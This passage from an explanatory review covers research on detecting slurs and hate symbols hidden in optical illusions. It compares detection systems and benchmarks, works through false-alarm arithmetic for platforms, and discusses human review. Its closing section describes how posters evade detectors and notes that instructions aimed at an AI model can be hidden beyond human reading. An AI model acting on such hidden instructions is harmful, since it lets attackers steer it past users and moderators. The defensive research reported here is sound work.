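Most of the improvement comes from the extra views. The gate adds 4.1 points over equal weights, which is not much more than the variation between runs. Its weights still make sense. For hidden words, the gate relies mostly on the smoothed view. For plain symbols, it also uses the views that separate figure from ground, and it shifts towards the smoothed view as the symbols get fainter.

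The test is stricter than a random split because Chen and Soydaner kept the test messages out of training. But the 39 symbol pictures show only 18 different symbols, so a system tested on one picture may have trained on another picture of the same symbol. Performance dropped when the researchers held out whole families of symbols, though they do not report by how much.

The system made 58 errors on the 1,170 test images, 41 of them misses and 17 false alarms. It detected nearly all the hate speech, whether plain or faint, and 98.0% of the plain symbols, but only 90.3% of the faint ones. In one case, it failed to separate a faint symbol from a textured scene. The gate gave most weight to the smoothed view, and the system matched the symbol to a digit.

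We can learn little about harmless illusions in general from the 17 false alarms, because the harmless images all hide digits. The system caught 95.9% of the hateful images (its recall) and passed 90.6% of the harmless ones (its specificity), so the test must have contained about 990 hateful images and 180 harmless ones. TrustAIRLab's *Hateful Illlusions*, the code page for the dataset, lists 30 images of each digit, so each of the three runs probably used images of two digits.

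A platform would also have to deal with harmless hidden words, logos and faces. A system that had only learned to tell digits from everything else would do equally well on this test, but it might flag a hidden birthday greeting as readily as a slur. The false-alarm rate also depends on training details. Reducing the weight of the gate term from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the rate from 9.4% to 15.6%, while recall hardly changed.

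The system is better suited to tasks with a short, fixed list of answers. When choosing among ten answers in *Illusory VQA*, a version with a fully retrained CLIP recognized 96.0% of the hidden digits, 85.5% of the clothing and 97.6% of the animals. People scored 96.7%, 74.6% and 93.0%.

### Seven chances to answer

Chen and Soydaner also report a score of 98.2% on HC-Bench in a test without CLIP, the library or the gate. A small open model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answered questions about the different views one at a time, and an image counted as correct if any of the transformed views led to a valid answer. The same model scored 17.0% on the original images.

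This rule rewards the number of attempts. If a model had a 30% chance of being right on each of seven independent attempts, at least one would be right

1 − 0.7⁷ ≈ 92%

of the time. A moderation system doesn't know which of its answers is right, so it needs a rule for choosing among them. The test also followed the question format of Li and colleagues, in which some questions contain the answer.

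Liu and colleagues tested how much the scoring rule affects measured accuracy. They built FreqBlind, a set of 6,000 illusions that hide either the outline of an object or a string of four letters, with half of the strings being real words and half invented. They then gave the seven views to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At least one view produced the right answer for 45.1% of the outlines, but accuracy was 19.4% when the most common answer counted as the model's choice. For the strings, the figures were 43.0% and 23.0%.

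Their system, ControlTrace, avoids the choice by reconstructing the control image. It uses a small network (8.4 million parameters) trained on pairs of illusions and their control images. Given a new illusion, the network estimates the control image, which a multimodal model then reads. This raised accuracy on outlines to 60.2%, compared with 33.3% for Tu and colleagues' SMSP and 6.3% for the original images. On the four-letter strings, ControlTrace scored 61.6%, about the same as SMSP's 63.4%. The extra step takes about 7 milliseconds.

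A clean reconstruction doesn't guarantee a correct reading. When Liu and colleagues replaced real words with anagrams, accuracy fell by 31.8 points. The new arrangement of letters may explain part of the drop, but the model also seems to use patterns in English to fill in unclear parts. Those patterns help less with a hidden username or web address.

### A teacher with a better view

The systems described so far add more views or a second network to the model. Peng and colleagues instead trained the model itself to read hidden text from the original image. They had found that Qwen3.5-9B represents the hidden characters only weakly, but reads them much better when it also receives a reduced view. Their method, SQUINT OPSD, published in October 2026, uses the reduced view during training so that the model can later read the text without it.

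The method is a form of distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. Both start as the same Qwen3.5-9B. The teacher stays frozen and receives the original image, a copy at one eighth of the width and height, and the correct transcription. The student receives only the original image. Training has four steps:

1. The student transcribes the image as well as it can.
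2. At each point in that transcription, the student and the teacher each give a probability to every possible next text token, which is a character or piece of a word.
3. The software measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are.
4. It adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The loss is

L = E[ Σₜ JSD( P_T(· | x, v, q, h, y₍<t₎) ‖ P_S(· | x, q, y₍<t₎) ) ]

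P_T and P_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the token at position t. The original image is x, the reduced view is v, the instruction is q, the correct text is h, and y₍<t₎ is what the student has written so far. E is the average over images and transcriptions. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities P and Q with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

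JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½ Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ Qᵢ ln(Qᵢ/Mᵢ)

The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical. Suppose the next token decides whether the answer reports any text at all. The teacher gives a 90% probability to starting a transcription and 10% to an empty answer, while the student gives 10% and 90%. The divergence is about 0.37. If training moves the student to 80% and 20%, it falls to about 0.01.

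The training set had 5,905 examples. Roughly 3,500 were synthetic images, about a third of which contained no text. The remaining examples were ordinary reading tasks and questions about images, which help the model keep its other skills. No complete string from the synthetic images appears in SquintBench.

### What the training achieved

Peng and colleagues compared SQUINT OPSD with three alternatives. The first gives the untrained model the reduced view along with each image. The second is ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the correct transcription token by token. The third is DAPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model transcribes each image eight times and learns from the attempts with the highest ANLS. The table also gives results on scanned documents (DocVQA), general text reading (OCRBench, scored out of 1,000) and science diagrams (AI2D).

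| Method | SquintBench | DocVQA | OCRBench | AI2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.50 | 95.93 | 879 | 86.66 |
| Reduced view added at use | 58.96 | 95.37 | 834 | 52.36 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.47 | 64.73 | 722 | 85.52 |
| DAPO | 73.55 | 92.31 | 728 | 82.12 |
| SQUINT OPSD | 88.61 | 92.98 | 833 | 85.33 |

SQUINT OPSD did best on hidden text and only slightly weakened the model's other abilities. It lost about 3 points on DocVQA and 46 on OCRBench, which would still be noticeable in a product that reads invoices. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model much worse at reading documents. DAPO did less damage there, but scored only about 1 point higher than fine-tuning on hidden text. One likely reason for this small gain is that ANLS gives no credit for a badly wrong transcription, so when all eight attempts at an image score zero, the model has no better attempt to learn from.

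The skill carried over to images from other sources. On HC-Bench, the trained model read 25 of the 56 hidden texts (44.6%), while the untrained model read one and the two human readers averaged 35.7%. On AdvOCR, the model's score rose from 3.7% to 66.7% after training. It also read 90.5% of the random strings in the researchers' generated scenes, up from 26.0% before training.

Training changed the encoder itself, so a linear probe could identify Chinese characters from its features with an AUC of 0.975, up from 0.718, and Latin letters with 0.779, up from 0.612. But when the trained model received only the reduced view, it scored 49.64 on SquintBench instead of 88.61. A platform would have to stop shrinking its images before switching to such a model.

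SquintBench, the main benchmark used by Peng and colleagues, contains only images with text, so it doesn't measure or penalize how often the trained model reports text in images that have none. The training set includes examples without text, which should discourage this error, but Peng and colleagues do not give a false-alarm rate.

### Which parts of the method matter

The researchers repeated the training with different information for the teacher:

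| What the teacher received besides the original image | SquintBench |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.96 |
| The correct text | 41.79 |
| The reduced view | 54.68 |
| The reduced view and a wrong text | 64.00 |
| The correct text and another image's reduced view | 78.60 |
| The correct text and the reduced view | 88.61 |

The correct text alone helps surprisingly little, and Peng and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They took 123 images with text for which the untrained student was about to give an empty answer. A teacher that had only the correct text still ranked the empty answer first for 106 of them, as if the student's decision outweighed the hint. When the teacher also had the reduced view, it did so for only five.

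The two rows with mismatched information suggest that part of the benefit doesn't depend on what the reduced view shows. Adding a small copy of the wrong image to the correct text raised the score from 41.79 to 78.60, even though that copy can't help anyone read the right image. A wrong text was also better than none. The extra material may make the teacher more likely to report text, which would help a student whose most damaging error is to report none. The matching view adds another 10 points, presumably by showing which characters are plausible. Peng and colleagues did not run the empty-answer test with mismatched views, so this remains a guess.

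The teaching method also matters. The next table compares transcriptions written by the teacher with those written by the student, and a single target token at each position with the teacher's full set of probabilities.

| Who wrote the transcription | Single target token | Full probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 68.31 | 77.57 |
| Student | 72.67 | 88.61 |

When the student learns from its own transcriptions, the teacher can correct the mistakes the student makes. The teacher's full probabilities also show which wrong characters are nearly right, for example that an 8 could be a 6 but is unlikely to be a 1.

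The method depends on a competent teacher. On InternVL 3.5-8B, another open model, it reached 73.37, compared with 60.87 for ordinary fine-tuning. On the smaller Ministral 3-3B it reached only 12.51, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 48.11. The Ministral teacher often failed to copy the correct text even though it was in the prompt. Given the name "Megan Kelley Hall", it produced a description of a book and a list of authors.

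### One correct flag in a thousand

A test set in which most images are hateful says little about a platform where hardly any are. Suppose 1 upload in 10,000 is a hateful illusion, and the platform runs Adaptive View Retrieval on all of them, with the recall of 95.9% and specificity of 90.6% that Chen and Soydaner measured. The probability that a flagged image is really hateful is

(0.959 × 0.0001) / (0.959 × 0.0001 + 0.094 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.001

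or about one in a thousand. In 10 million uploads, the system would catch 959 of the 1,000 hateful illusions and also flag about 940,000 harmless images. The retrained CLIP classifier, with a false-alarm rate of 7%, would do only slightly better.

This calculation assumes that the 90.6% applies to ordinary photographs, but Chen and Soydaner measured it on illusions that hide digits. The rate could be better for photographs, since they contain no hidden shape to misjudge. But a brightness threshold turns any photograph into blobs, and the rate could be worse if some of these resemble a symbol.

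For half of its flags to be correct, a detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000. Demonstrating a rate that low takes a large test, because even a detector that raised no false alarms on 30,000 harmless photographs could still have a true rate of about 1 in 10,000.

### A first stage and human review

One way to reduce false alarms is to check first whether an image has any hidden structure, and to run the more specific detector only on images that do. This seems feasible, because the probe that Peng and colleagues trained to detect hidden text reached an AUC of 0.981 at its best. If its scores for images with and without hidden text follow normal distributions with equal variance, a threshold that catches 90% of the images with hidden text would also flag about 5% of those without.

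If the platform ran such a first stage before Adaptive View Retrieval, and the two made their errors independently, it would catch 863 of the 1,000 hateful illusions and flag about 47,000 harmless images. One flag in 55 would be correct instead of one in a thousand, but the platform would miss about 100 more hateful images.

These figures are probably optimistic. The probe was trained on generated scenes, and the examples without text came from the same generator, so nobody knows how it would respond to holiday photos, logos or patterned wallpaper. It would also correctly send harmless illusions to the second stage. That stage then has to tell a slur from a friendly greeting, a task that Chen and Soydaner's test doesn't cover.

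Human reviewers would still have to make the final decision. At ten seconds per image, checking the single-stage system's 940,000 false alarms would take about 2,600 hours. Adding the first stage would cut this to about 130 hours, which a small team could manage. Chen and Soydaner recommend human oversight, and their system makes it easier by showing reviewers which message the system matched and which view contributed most. Reviewers should see that view next to the original, because people who only glance at the original often miss the hidden message.

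A platform would probably need more than one detector. Adaptive View Retrieval can only identify messages in its library, so it suits slurs and symbols that moderators already know. SQUINT OPSD can read strings that were not in its training data, such as a new web address, but the researchers trained it to transcribe text and did not test it on symbols.

### When attackers adapt

People who post these images can change them to evade a detector once they know it exists. Chen and Soydaner acknowledge that their system is vulnerable to this. Neither they nor Peng and colleagues tested their systems against deliberate evasion.

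The measured recall overstates the protection against a persistent user. An image that the system misses 4.1% of the time sounds safe, but the same message can appear in any number of scenes. If the system's errors on different scenes are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of 30 versions is

1 − 0.959³⁰ ≈ 72%

For faint symbols, which it misses 9.7% of the time, the chance is about 95%. In practice the errors would overlap, because some messages are easier to detect than others. A platform can also slow trial and error by limiting how many images a new account can post and not explaining which check an image failed.

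A change of image generator may be a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues trained ControlTrace on images made with QR Code Monster, and its accuracy on outlines fell to 4.8% on images from a different ControlNet for QR codes. SMSP, which needs no training, scored 22.6% on the same images. A trained system can learn patterns specific to one generator as well as the general properties of hidden content. SQUINT OPSD could have the same problem, because the generated images used to train it also came from QR Code Monster. Training on images from several generators should help, as should using a method that needs no training alongside the trained one.

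Attackers can't make a message meant for people too faint for people to read, so they couldn't get it past a detector that reads everything people can. On SquintBench, the remaining gap between detectors and people is about 10 points. An instruction aimed at an AI model doesn't have to be readable by people, so a company that trains its assistant to read hidden text should also train its safety check to read it.

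Detectors can also adapt. Users and moderators will report some of the images that get through, and each report gives the platform a new template or training example. The platform could also generate many scenes with a newly reported slur hidden in them, as Qu and colleagues did with theirs, so that its detector learns the word's shape and not just the reported picture.
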